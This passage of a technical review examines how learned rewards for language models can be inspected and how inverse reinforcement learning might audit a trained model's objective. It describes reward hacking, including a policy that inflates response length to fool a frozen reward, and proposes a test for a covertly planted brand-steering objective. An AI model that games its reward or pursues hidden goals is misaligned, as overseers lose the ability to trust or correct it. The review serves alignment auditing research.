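Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data also reduces the ambiguity when each determines something the other leaves open. For example, a numerical rating for one response per prompt would determine the constants that demonstrations leave free. However, they find that most sources leave similar things open if the environment stays the same. Ratings and comparisons also depend on a planner, because the people who give them may be biased. Consistent data wouldn't rule out such a bias, since an annotator who always preferred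 the worse response would be perfectly consistent.

The analyst has to assume something about the expert that no observation can establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions of this kind. Even a weak assumption, such as that the expert prefers correct sums to incorrect ones and that $\beta$ has the same sign for every topic, rules out the anti-rational explanation everywhere. It doesn't rule out habits, since an expert can care about sums and still say "Ask your doctor" without thinking.

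Some uses don't need a unique reward, as Abbeel and Ng showed for imitation. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) keep many rewards that explain the demonstrations and train a policy that hedges between them. Their method, PG-BROIL, outperformed earlier imitation methods in their experiments. A grader could similarly score each pair of responses with several plausible rewards and leave the pair to a person when the rewards disagree.

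Hedging across candidate rewards works only if the analyst has already excluded most of the alternatives. If the set contains every reward together with its negative, some rewards will rank any pair of outputs one way and others will rank it the opposite way, so the grader can never pick the better output.

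## Inspecting what the reward responds to

A recovered reward is a definite function, so anyone who has it can study what raises its score, even though the demonstrations may not settle what the expert preferred. Finding that a property raises the score doesn't prove that the expert valued it, because the choice of negative examples or features can have the same effect. Engineers can still use the finding to predict what the reward will favour as a grader or a training target.

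The usual alternative is to train a policy on the reward and watch how it behaves. If it behaves badly, it is often hard to tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They also expect goals to stay simpler than the behaviour that achieves them, and borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city can't predict the driver's next turn but knows that the trip will end at the airport. However, a neural network that learns a simple goal from examples may compute it in a complicated or mistaken way.

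### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which a network's output is most sensitive. One kind takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel, and another blurs a patch of the image and measures how much the reward changes. Michaud and colleagues used such maps to form guesses about a reward, then tested them with artificial inputs. They found mistakes even though they had fitted their networks directly to the true reward, which is an easier task than IRL.

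In one test, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then covers. The reward network receives images from before and after each move. Its output should depend on where the goal is in the first image and whether the agent covers that square in the second, but the saliency map showed that it barely depended on the first image. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of about 1 whenever the second image showed no goal. When they deleted the goal from the grid, the network's output rose to about 1. When they added a second goal and let the agent reach one of the two, the output was about 0.

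This wrong rule did surprisingly little harm. On a grid with two permanent goals, policies trained on the network's reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The network's reward values were all wrong, but they were still slightly higher for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. The rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head straight for it.

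The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The map showed that the network responded to the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. Removing the display made the network's output noisy, which confirmed the dependence, but it didn't widen the gap with the true reward. A policy trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, 58% of what the true reward achieved, compared with 41% when the display was present.

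A saliency map treats every change in the reward as important, even if it doesn't affect the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves that policy unchanged, while a tiny change that swaps the two best options alters it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can give a false sense of security, since they may reveal a flaw but can't guarantee there is none. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) raises a related doubt about saliency maps of game-playing agents, and proposes testing a person's interpretation of a map by changing the game, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout.

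### Rewriting the reward into a simpler equivalent

Since many rewards lead to the same behaviour, one can choose the most readable of them to inspect. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search over all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by potential shaping, and pick the one with the fewest large values or the one that changes most smoothly from step to step.

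Jenner and Gleave's search worked well on rewards that they had obscured themselves. They took a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and added shaping, in one case at random, until the goal was unrecognisable. The search recovered something close to the original. It failed on a reward that AIRL had learned from demonstrations in the same grid, which remained unreadable. They conclude that AIRL had not simply learned a shaped version of the true reward. The failure was informative because whatever remains after the search can't be harmless shaping.

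The method is less useful for text. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping can move a response's whole reward onto its last token, leaving zero on the others. No equivalent reward has a smaller sum of absolute token rewards, so a search for a sparse reward can return only the total score, which doesn't explain why the response received it.

Another option is to train a small decision tree to imitate the reward, one of several approaches that *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) reviews. The tree is easy to read, but Michaud and colleagues object that it may leave out the flaws that make the original reward dangerous.

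### Changing one property of an output

For text, a more natural method is to edit a response and see how the score changes. Comparing average scores between groups of responses is not enough, because if the angry replies in a dataset also contain more spelling errors, a reward that depends only on spelling will appear to penalize anger.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rewrite each response, aiming to change only one property, such as its sentiment. Rewriters rarely change only that property. The researchers reversed the sentiment of a set of chat responses and then reversed it back, which should have restored the original rewards. The distribution of rewards shifted, so the rewriter must have changed other properties too.

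They correct for this by comparing the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for a positive tone and 0.3 for clean spelling, every original has typing errors, and the rewriter always fixes them. Making a negative response positive then raises its reward by 0.8, while making a positive one negative lowers it by only 0.2. Both figures are wrong because they include the 0.3 for spelling. If both texts are rewrites, both have clean spelling, and the difference is 0.5 in either direction.

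Reber and colleagues prove that the correction works under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward independently of the property under study. The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward increases with length only in harmless answers. The method then measures the effect of harmlessness at whatever length the rewriter tends to produce. It also tests only properties that somebody thought to edit.

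### Eight named features

Wiliński and colleagues build the reward from a short list of named features, so they don't need to probe an opaque network. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness rating, a harmlessness rating, the shares of five topics, and length. The topics come from a standard statistical method that groups words by how they occur together. A logistic classifier takes 44 terms, which are the eight features, their squares and all their pairwise products, and the reward is $\log D$.

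The main experiments use 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half meant to test helpfulness and half harmlessness. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once as if for an adult and once as if for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Each audience has its own classifier, but a single policy serves both, with a label in its system prompt specifying the audience.

These rewards did better in training than as graders, where they had only the modest success described earlier. The table gives win rates against the untrained Instruct version of each policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and ties are left out. The first three columns of results are for Qwen2.5-3B and the last is for Gemma 3 4B. "Direct reward" means training on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without a classifier. DPO used GPT-5.1's answers as the preferred responses and saved Qwen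 responses as the rejected ones, even when training Gemma.

| Training | Starting model | Adults | Children | Both | Gemma, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Instruct | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO | Instruct | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | Instruct | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | Instruct | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO | SFT | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
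| Direct reward | SFT | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED | SFT | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The evidence for PARED comes mostly from one small model, Qwen, for which the best recipe was SFT followed by PARED. Training Qwen on the direct reward after SFT made it worse, which suggests that the classifier learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to weigh the features. For Gemma, however, a plain average of two ratings, with no learned weights, beat PARED by 14 points after SFT and by 17 without it.

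With only 500 demonstrations, PARED brought Qwen to 64.6% starting from the Instruct model and 65.5% starting from the SFT model, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone. Wiliński and colleagues also tested PARED on general chat prompts from UltraFeedback, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. There it reached 71.7% starting from the Instruct model and 66.6% starting from the SFT model, compared with 56.1% for SFT alone.

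### How a length shortcut played out

One PARED experiment shows how reading coefficients can help an engineer. The researchers fitted the classifiers once, froze them, and trained the SFT version of Qwen on the resulting reward.

Length enters the classifier as the number of tokens divided by 2,048. The coefficients, which were visible before training began, were +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children on length, and +2.75 and +0.88 on squared length. Since all four are positive, these terms always favor greater length, up to the cap of 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the odds that the classifier assigns to "expert" by about 11 for adults and 8 for children, before any interaction with other features.

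The expert demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The policy's outputs were already slightly longer at the start, averaging 574 tokens over the first 50 training steps. Training on the reward lengthened them to an average of 1,480 over the last 50.

Meanwhile, the held-out AUC fell to 0.076, so the classifier now rated a policy response as more expert-like than an expert demonstration about 92% of the time. But the model's win rate against Instruct, as scored by the judge, was 58.1%, about 21 points below that of the SFT model it started from.

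In a matched run, the researchers refitted the classifiers throughout training, with half the weight on recent responses. Response length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate was 85.8%. In 84.2% of direct comparisons, the judge preferred this model to the one trained with the frozen reward.

Refitting limited the drift but did not eliminate it. At 648 tokens, the responses were still 22% longer than the demonstrations. Measured across all eight features, the policy also ended further from the demonstrations than it began. Its win rate rose anyway, so a closer match to the expert on these features can't explain the increase. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured a particular style or length.

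A simpler repair was to remove length from the feature list. The frozen reward then gave a win rate of 83.7%, and the refitted one 84.6%. Someone who had noticed the coefficients could therefore have made this repair without refitting and with little apparent loss in win rate, which isn't possible with an opaque scorer.

Even so, the coefficients don't perfectly predict whether a policy will take a shortcut, because that also depends on where the policy starts and what else it can improve. When training started from the Instruct model, a frozen reward over the same eight features caused no comparable growth in length.

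### What the coefficients mean

Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to interpret than they look, because each is a score from Gemma 3 27B. A reader can inspect the coefficient but not the judgement it multiplies. The scores also depend on the wording of the scoring prompts. The helpfulness prompt caps any refusal at 1 or 2 out of 10, even if the user asked for something dangerous, so the feature measures compliance. A reader who found a negative weight on it might conclude that the expert preferred to be unhelpful, when the expert had only refused harmful requests.

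Interactions between features further complicate interpretation. In the children's reward from the length experiment, the apparent preference for length is partly a preference for long refusals. The reward's coefficient is −4.52 on helpfulness times length and +4.32 on harmlessness times length. If a refusal rated 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness has the same topic shares as a dangerous answer rated 9 and 1, 200 extra tokens multiply the refusal's odds of being judged the expert's by about twice as much as they multiply the dangerous answer's.

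This agrees with the instructions behind the demonstrations. For children, GPT-5.1 was instructed to refuse questions on anything even slightly controversial and to give thorough explanations. For adults, it was instructed to be concise but not terse, yet the adult length coefficients are also positive. That result is more likely to come from GPT-5.1's default behavior than from its instructions.

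The data don't determine a unique length coefficient. Because the five topic shares add up to 1, length equals the sum of the five products of length and topic. Adding 1 to the length coefficient and subtracting 1 from each of the five product coefficients therefore leaves every response's score unchanged. The classifier favors small coefficients, which is why it returns one of these equivalent versions rather than another. The reward does determine how a particular response's score changes when its length changes, so that change is safer to report than any single coefficient.

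The feature list also limits what anyone can discover. The adult instructions told GPT-5.1 to help users who ask how to bypass parental controls, and the children's instructions told it to refuse. None of the eight features isolates this difference between the two experts, so it can only slightly shift the averages for compliance and harmlessness, where a reader would not recognise it.

PARED's test was unusually easy in this respect. The instructions for the demonstrations named helpfulness and safety as the two qualities to optimise, and the analysts then used ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness as features. With human demonstrators, nobody would know in advance which qualities to use as features.

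Two control experiments suggest that much of what the classifiers learned had little to do with those instructions. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the expert instructions and one with neutral ones, the AUC was only 0.676, compared with 0.875 when the other set came from GPT-OSS-20B. A single classifier for both audiences, with no indication of the audience, did as well as the separate ones, at 0.873. The separate rewards may still rank responses differently. One could test this by using the adult reward to pick responses for children and checking whether the results get worse.

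A computer can also learn the features. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural reward and then applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The last step of the reward network is linear, so each feature adds a fixed multiple of its activity to the score, apart from a reconstruction error. This removes the need for an analyst's list, but a person still has to work out what each feature means from the responses that activate it most. Finding features that reflect cheating also requires known examples of it. The method flags a feature if its contribution on those examples is at least two standard deviations above normal, so it may well miss a kind of cheating that nobody has noticed yet.

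### Rewards written as programs

A program can express conditions and sequences that a weighted sum can't, and a programmer can read it line by line. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, use a language model to write the reward as Python code. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads some expert trajectories and some random ones, and writes a first set of reward programs.
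2. A fitness score based on AIRL's objective measures how well each program gives high values to expert states and low values to the others.
3. The language model receives a promising program together with states that it scored wrongly, and revises it. The best 20 or so programs survive, and this repeats for up to 100 rounds.
4. If needed, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best program, and the states that the policy visits become new negative examples.

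Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. GRACE had eight expert trajectories per level, while GAIL had 2,000. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded on some of the levels, with training on the true reward for comparison:

| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
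| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between two others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Sort objects by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE can outperform the true reward because its programs also reward partial progress, such as moving closer to the target, while the true reward is given only for success. The comparison with GAIL is less even than the number of trajectories suggests, because GAIL's scorer worked from pictures of the grid, whereas GRACE's programs used a table listing the object in each square.

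On four simulated robot bodies, with GPT-4o writing the code, GRACE scored slightly higher than GAIL and AIRL on two and about the same as AIRL on a third. On the fourth, the humanoid, it scored 5,809, while GAIL and AIRL scored about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's posture. They also trained policies for three tasks in the clock app of a simulated Android phone.

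Reading the programs reveals problems. An early BabyAI program gave the full reward of 100 whenever the target object was missing from the grid, on the assumption that the agent must have picked it up. Michaud and colleagues needed saliency maps and artificial inputs to find much the same mistake, but here it was visible in a couple of lines of code. A later version gives no reward in that case.

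The reward program for setting a phone timer counts the task as done once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. Whether that is correct depends on what the user wanted, but the code at least makes the question obvious. The program also has a less visible flaw. It searches the request for numerals and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none, so it would reward a one-minute timer when the user asked for "half an hour".

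Readable code can still mislead someone who relies on its comments. In one program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment describes a line as adding a bonus when a certain measurement is negative. The line actually adds twice the smaller of zero and the measurement, which lowers the reward when the measurement is negative. The comment records what the language model meant to write, but only the arithmetic affects training. The program also refers to its inputs as "feature 0" and "feature 5", so readers have to look up what they measure.

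Fitting the examples perfectly didn't guarantee the right goal either. GRACE's programs separated expert states from other states with perfect accuracy on every BabyAI level. Yet for the two-doors task, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors, and for the sorting task, the reward sometimes ignored where the agent put the objects down. No negative example had shown the doors opened in the wrong order. A person who already knows the task can spot the missing condition in the code and supply such an example, but this fix isn't available to someone using IRL to find out what the task is.

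Rewards written as programs suit tasks where success depends on explicit facts. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code handles images poorly, and it is also poor at judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful. They suggest letting the program call other trained models for such judgements. That would bring back the difficulty with PARED's ratings, because reading the program would not show how those models reach their judgements.

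### A reward that people could edit

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (February 2026) propose correcting a learned reward as well as inspecting it. They would learn the reward from expert data alone, with no policy in the loop, and then maintain it like software. Automated attackers would search for outputs that the reward scores wrongly, people would review the most important cases, and each correction would have to pass regression tests before it took effect. A reward kept separate from any policy could also be used with several models.

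The paper proposes a research plan and gives a toy illustration, but reports no experimental results. Its most useful contribution is to state clearly the trade-off between making a reward easy to correct and making it generalise. A method that scores an output by its nearest stored examples is easy to correct because changing one example affects only the scores of nearby outputs, but for the same reason the correction may not reach a paraphrase of the same mistake. A deep network generalises better, but a correction may change its scores for unrelated outputs. Malomgré and Simoens hope to combine the two, for instance by dividing the reward into small modules that people can repair separately.

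If the policy is removed and the only data are expert outputs, the learned score measures how typical an output is of the expert, so an excellent but unusual answer will score low. Malomgré and Simoens allow for negative examples where they exist, and concede that without them the reward only implicitly treats everything outside the expert data as bad. In PARED's length experiment, the frozen reward, which people could read and reuse on its own, failed once a policy optimised it, while the version that continued to adapt to the policy kept working. The proposed audits would need to find such failures before a policy is optimised against the reward, and the paper offers no evidence that they can.

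They also suggest adding the reward to an agent's main task as potential shaping, which guides learning without changing the best policy. This means it couldn't stop a fully trained agent from doing something harmful that the main task rewards. For unsafe policies, they propose a hard penalty instead.

After a hundred corrections, an edited reward might be a much better grader, but its scores would reflect the editors' judgement as well as the expert's demonstrations. Anyone who wanted to learn what the expert valued would need to keep the unedited version.

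## Inferring the objective of a trained language model

The expert can also be a language model already trained with reinforcement learning. Its developers know which reward they used, but outside auditors usually don't, and the model may have learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Applying IRL to the model's outputs might reveal what it learned.

To test whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a language model's objective, researchers train a base model on a known reward $R^*$ of their own choosing. They collect outputs from before and after the training, infer a reward $\hat R$ from these outputs alone, and compare it with $R^*$.

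A trained model's objective is in one respect easier to infer than a person's, because the analyst knows the reference policy and the sign of $\beta$. If training included a KL penalty for leaving the base model, $\pi_B$, and the trained model, $\pi_E$, is optimal for that penalized objective, then $R^*$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_E/\pi_B)$ plus a constant for each prompt. But real training stops short of the optimal policy and has side effects, so the log-ratio also reflects changes that $R^*$ did not reward.

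### Models trained against toxicity

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied this design in *Insights from the Inverse* to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. $R^*$ came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. To infer $\hat R$, they froze the base model and trained one linear layer on its internal representation of a text. The loss falls as the non-toxic text in a pair scores further above the toxic one, and it penalises pairs scored in the wrong order more heavily.

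In the first experiment, a toy task, the smaller model completed sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]". Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions used an adjective from a toxic list, and afterwards none did. The number of different non-toxic adjectives the model used also fell from 50 to 31, although $R^*$ scored them all the same apart from random noise. A reward that explained these outputs perfectly would favor some harmless adjectives over others, a preference that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

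The main experiment used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, with 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The inferred rewards predicted the labels with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also edited comments and watched the scores:

| Edit | $R^*$ | $\hat R$, 70M | $\hat R$, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult removed from a complaint | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
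| Obscenity removed from a taunt | −3.23 → 2.26 | −1.34 → 2.70 | −9.29 → −2.02 |
| Swearing added to a comment on history | 5.19 → −1.92 | 15.87 → 1.77 | 16.02 → −9.58 |
| Swearing added to a comment on a city | 2.42 → −3.14 | 11.50 → 0.77 | 11.04 → −18.43 |
| Polite notice paraphrased | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |

The first four edits all moved the inferred rewards in the right direction, though the first barely changed the smaller model's reward. The paraphrase is more worrying because it left $R^*$ almost unchanged but lowered the larger model's reward by 10.5 points, more than removing an insult raised it.

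The paper's average scores for toxic and non-toxic comments need to be swapped. The text gives 11.06 for toxic comments and 1.07 for non-toxic ones with the smaller model, and 7.10 and −18.63 with the larger. The surrounding discussion and the edited examples only make sense if toxic comments average 1.07 and −18.63.

The corrected averages help explain another discrepancy. An appendix reports that the smaller model's reward caught 50% of toxic test comments and passed 99.2% of the others, which makes its accuracy 74.6%, not the headline 84.15%. For the larger model, the corresponding figures are 95.2% and 74.0%, which make its accuracy 84.6%. These results are consistent with a cut-off at zero, which suits the smaller model poorly because its average toxic comment scores above zero. If the scores are roughly normal, a cut-off midway between the two averages would give accuracies of about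 83% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, much closer to the headline figures. A model's outputs don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so an auditor needs labelled examples to choose the cut-off.

The researchers then trained the original models on the inferred rewards, with 15 random seeds. The figures show how often the resulting models wrote toxic text on a separate set of prompts:

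| Model | Before training | Trained on $R^*$ | Trained on $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The smaller model's apparent improvement over $R^*$ is within the variation between seeds. For the larger model, there was hardly any effect to reproduce. A good toxicity classifier from any source would probably pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that the reward came from the model.

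### How much the labels supply

In the method description, the positive examples are non-toxic outputs from the trained model, and the negatives are toxic outputs from the base model. The training details instead describe a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic labelled comments. In either case, which texts count as good depends partly on toxicity labels.

Suppose a base model writes toxic text 24% of the time and the trained model 22% of the time. An analyst who keeps only non-toxic outputs from the trained model and only toxic outputs from the base model will recover a reward that strongly penalizes toxicity. If the analyst swaps the two models, there will still be plenty of outputs of each kind, so the analyst will recover much the same reward but attribute it to the wrong model.

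Those percentages are close to the figures for the 410M model, which barely changed when trained on $R^*$. Yet the reward inferred for the 410M model was the more accurate of the two. It is hard to see how such a clear preference could be inferred from such a small change in behaviour without information from the labels.

The inferred rewards also predicted human labels slightly better than $R^*$ did. That is useful for a toxicity filter, but it is a reason for suspicion in an audit, because a faithful copy of $R^*$ should reproduce its errors. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with $R^*$ on 72.0% of test comments, compared with 64.2% if every comment were classified as non-toxic. Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, since $\hat R$ classified about 61% of the comments as toxic and $R^*$ about 36%. A rank correlation between the two scores would not depend on the cut-off.

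Joselowitz and colleagues ran a partial control by repeating the procedure with models that reinforcement learning had failed to make less toxic. The reward inferred from the smaller of these models classified every comment as non-toxic, so its accuracy was 50%. The procedure therefore depends on the demonstrations in some way and doesn't always produce a reward that penalizes toxicity. But the control doesn't test whether the procedure would recover a different objective from a model that had one.

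### Sixty rewards from one run

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the 70M model's inferred reward after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of the saved versions classified comments about equally well but gave scores of very different sizes. Some gave non-toxic comments large positive scores, while others gave toxic comments large negative ones. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference and a practitioner could choose among them.

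I would not read much into the absolute values of the recovered rewards. A reward that gives 10 to harmless text and 0 to toxic text differs only by a constant from one that gives 0 and −10, so both rank the texts the same way. The size of the gap between the two scores may not mean much either. The loss as printed has no minimum, because widening that gap always lowers it, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops.

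Two rewards can classify comments equally well even if one responds to swear words and the other to hostility. Their average scores for toxic and non-toxic comments wouldn't reveal this difference, but their scores for a polite insult would. Also, 60 versions from a single run on a single dataset aren't a fair sample of the rewards that fit.

### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL deals with the ambiguity more systematically. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and uses the data to update it. The result, called the posterior, is wide if many different rewards remain plausible. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a linear reward $\hat R(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$ for an output $o$, with a normal prior centred on zero for each weight in $\theta$. Each pair consists of an output $o^+$ from the trained model and an output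 $o^-$ from the base model for the same prompt. The posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. No one can calculate this posterior exactly, so they approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

The most important change from the earlier work is that the trained model's output counts as the better one in each pair even if it is toxic, so toxicity labels play no part in fitting the weights. The inferred reward still separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUC of 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is the best evidence in these studies that outputs alone can reveal what a model was trained to avoid. However, the auditors knew what to look for and chose prompts that tend to provoke toxic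 text.

On the easier question of which output in a pair came from the trained model, the rewards were right 75% and 77% of the time. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the base models wrote toxic text at most 26% of the time, and most of the trained models did so no more than 2% of the time. Neither output is toxic in most pairs, so judging only by whether a text is toxic would give the right answer about 62% of the time. The rewards probably also reflect finer differences in toxicity or some other trace of the training.

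Bou and colleagues describe the reward's probabilities as well calibrated, but their reported Brier score of 0.053 is inconsistent with the reward misranking 24.8% of pairs. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. When the reward misranks a pair, it gives the correct order a probability below one half, so the squared error is more than 0.25. At that error rate, the score must be at least 0.062. They may have rescaled the probabilities before computing it.

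The method did worse on helpfulness, for which $R^*$ was a publicly available reward model. Pairwise accuracy was 0.725 with the 1B model and 0.729 with the 8B model. The AUC for single texts was 0.70 with both. Helpfulness takes many forms, and a linear score on a model's averaged internal states may be too crude to capture it, however large the model is.

### Why the posterior narrowed

Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The log-determinant fell from round to round, which they take as evidence that the procedure makes the reward less ambiguous.

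Splitting the data can't do this on its own. For two batches,

$$p(\theta \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid \theta)\,p(D_1 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

and it makes no difference whether one multiplies by the two likelihoods in turn or all at once. With exact calculations, five rounds give the same posterior as one round on all the data. Yet when the researchers compared a single-round fit with the five-round procedure on Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinants were −196 and −897.

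The paper doesn't report how much data the single-round fit used. If it used one fifth of the data, the difference is about what one would expect. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features of this kind. If the prior variance was 1, a log-determinant of −196 means the typical variance fell to about 0.91, so the data raised the precision (one divided by the variance) from 1 to 1.10. Five times as much data would raise it to about 1.50, giving a log-determinant of about −830.

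If the single-round fit used all the data, the drop must come from the approximation or from the optimiser, which ran for 3,000 steps in each round and so took five times as many steps in total as in the single-round fit. Narrowing from either cause wouldn't reflect new evidence about the reward.

The approximation causes a more serious problem because it ignores correlations between weights. If two features always differ by the same amount within a pair, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how the sum divides between them. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the difference between the weights has a variance of 2, however much data arrives. The approximation nevertheless shrinks both weights' variances. When each reaches 0.01, the approximate variance of the difference is 0.02, a hundred times too small. The log-determinant can therefore fall steadily while this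 ambiguity remains.

Even an exact posterior can narrow around a wrong answer, because its width depends on how much the data constrain the weights, given the assumptions. If the trained model also writes shorter replies, and length is the only feature, more data will make the analyst more certain of a preference for brevity. The reported results are consistent with this. Measured by log-determinant, the 8B model's helpfulness posterior is narrower than the 1B model's toxicity posterior (−1184 against −897), but the helpfulness reward was worse at judging single texts (0.70 against 0.83).

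Comparing widths between models is misleading too. Bou and colleagues cite the drop on toxicity from −897 in the smaller model to −1285 in the 8B model as a sign that rewards are easier to identify in larger models. But the 8B model has twice as many features (4,096), so its average per feature is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

### A warning signal and a failed reward

A posterior also gives a variance for the score of each output. If the features have an average of zero over the training texts, then under this approximation the variance is

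$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of weight $i$. This is a weighted squared distance from the average training text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data, and conclude that the reward reliably flags unfamiliar outputs. The formula builds in most of this correlation. Even the prior, which gives every weight the same variance, would produce higher uncertainty for more distant texts.

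The signal can still be useful for flagging unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. Showing that the Bayesian method adds anything would require comparing it with plain distance in the feature space, which needs no inferred reward.

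The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the policy learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words and no content. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent, relevant text, and toxicity fell about as much as with $R^*$. The researchers attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior. But they trained the policy only on the posterior's average weights, so the posterior's width could not have affected the result directly. By the later rounds, the posterior had been fitted to more data with more optimisation, and its average weights were evidently better. A single reward fitted to all the data might work just as well.

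### Learning from misranked pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity with failure-aware IRL. This method gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between their two scores. Like Bou and colleagues, they pair outputs by source. The table compares plain maximum-entropy IRL with two failure-aware versions of it for Pythia-410M. F1 combines precision and recall. The distance from $R^*$ ignores differences in scale and offset, and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

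| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| With failures found from the score gap | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| With failures found from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

According to the text, the version that needs no labels is closest to $R^*$, but in the table plain IRL is closer. The label-free version is the best classifier, so an auditor who chose a method by its classification results would pick a worse description of the training objective.

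Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. Any new constraint that excludes some of those rewards would shrink the set, even a false one. They then argue that the distance to the true reward cannot increase, but this doesn't follow, because a false constraint can exclude the rewards closest to the true one.

Choosing pairs by source makes some constraints false, because the trained model sometimes writes the more toxic output. A perfect toxicity reward would violate exactly these constraints, so the method would count the pairs as failures and push the reward to prefer the toxic output. This may be why the version without labels moved away from $R^*$. It could still be useful for training. In a retraining experiment on another small model, failure-aware rewards reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for $R^*$.

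### Controls for an audit

In all three studies, the researchers looked for a property they had trained into the model themselves. A more demanding experiment would train several copies of one base model on different rewards, such as rewards for politeness, brevity and simple vocabulary, and run the same inference on each with the same prompts. Each $\hat R$ should match its own model's $R^*$ better than it matches the other models' rewards. If every $\hat R$ penalized toxicity, that result would be coming from the prompts or features.

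Researchers should also run the procedure on a copy of the model with no further training. Two sets of samples from the same model differ only by chance, so a sound method should find nothing.

The hardest control is a planted objective. One team would train a model to do something unexpected, such as steering users towards a particular brand, and a second team that didn't know about it would try to discover it from the outputs. The second team could learn little from scores on hundreds of unnamed features, so it would have to edit outputs and see how the recovered reward changed.

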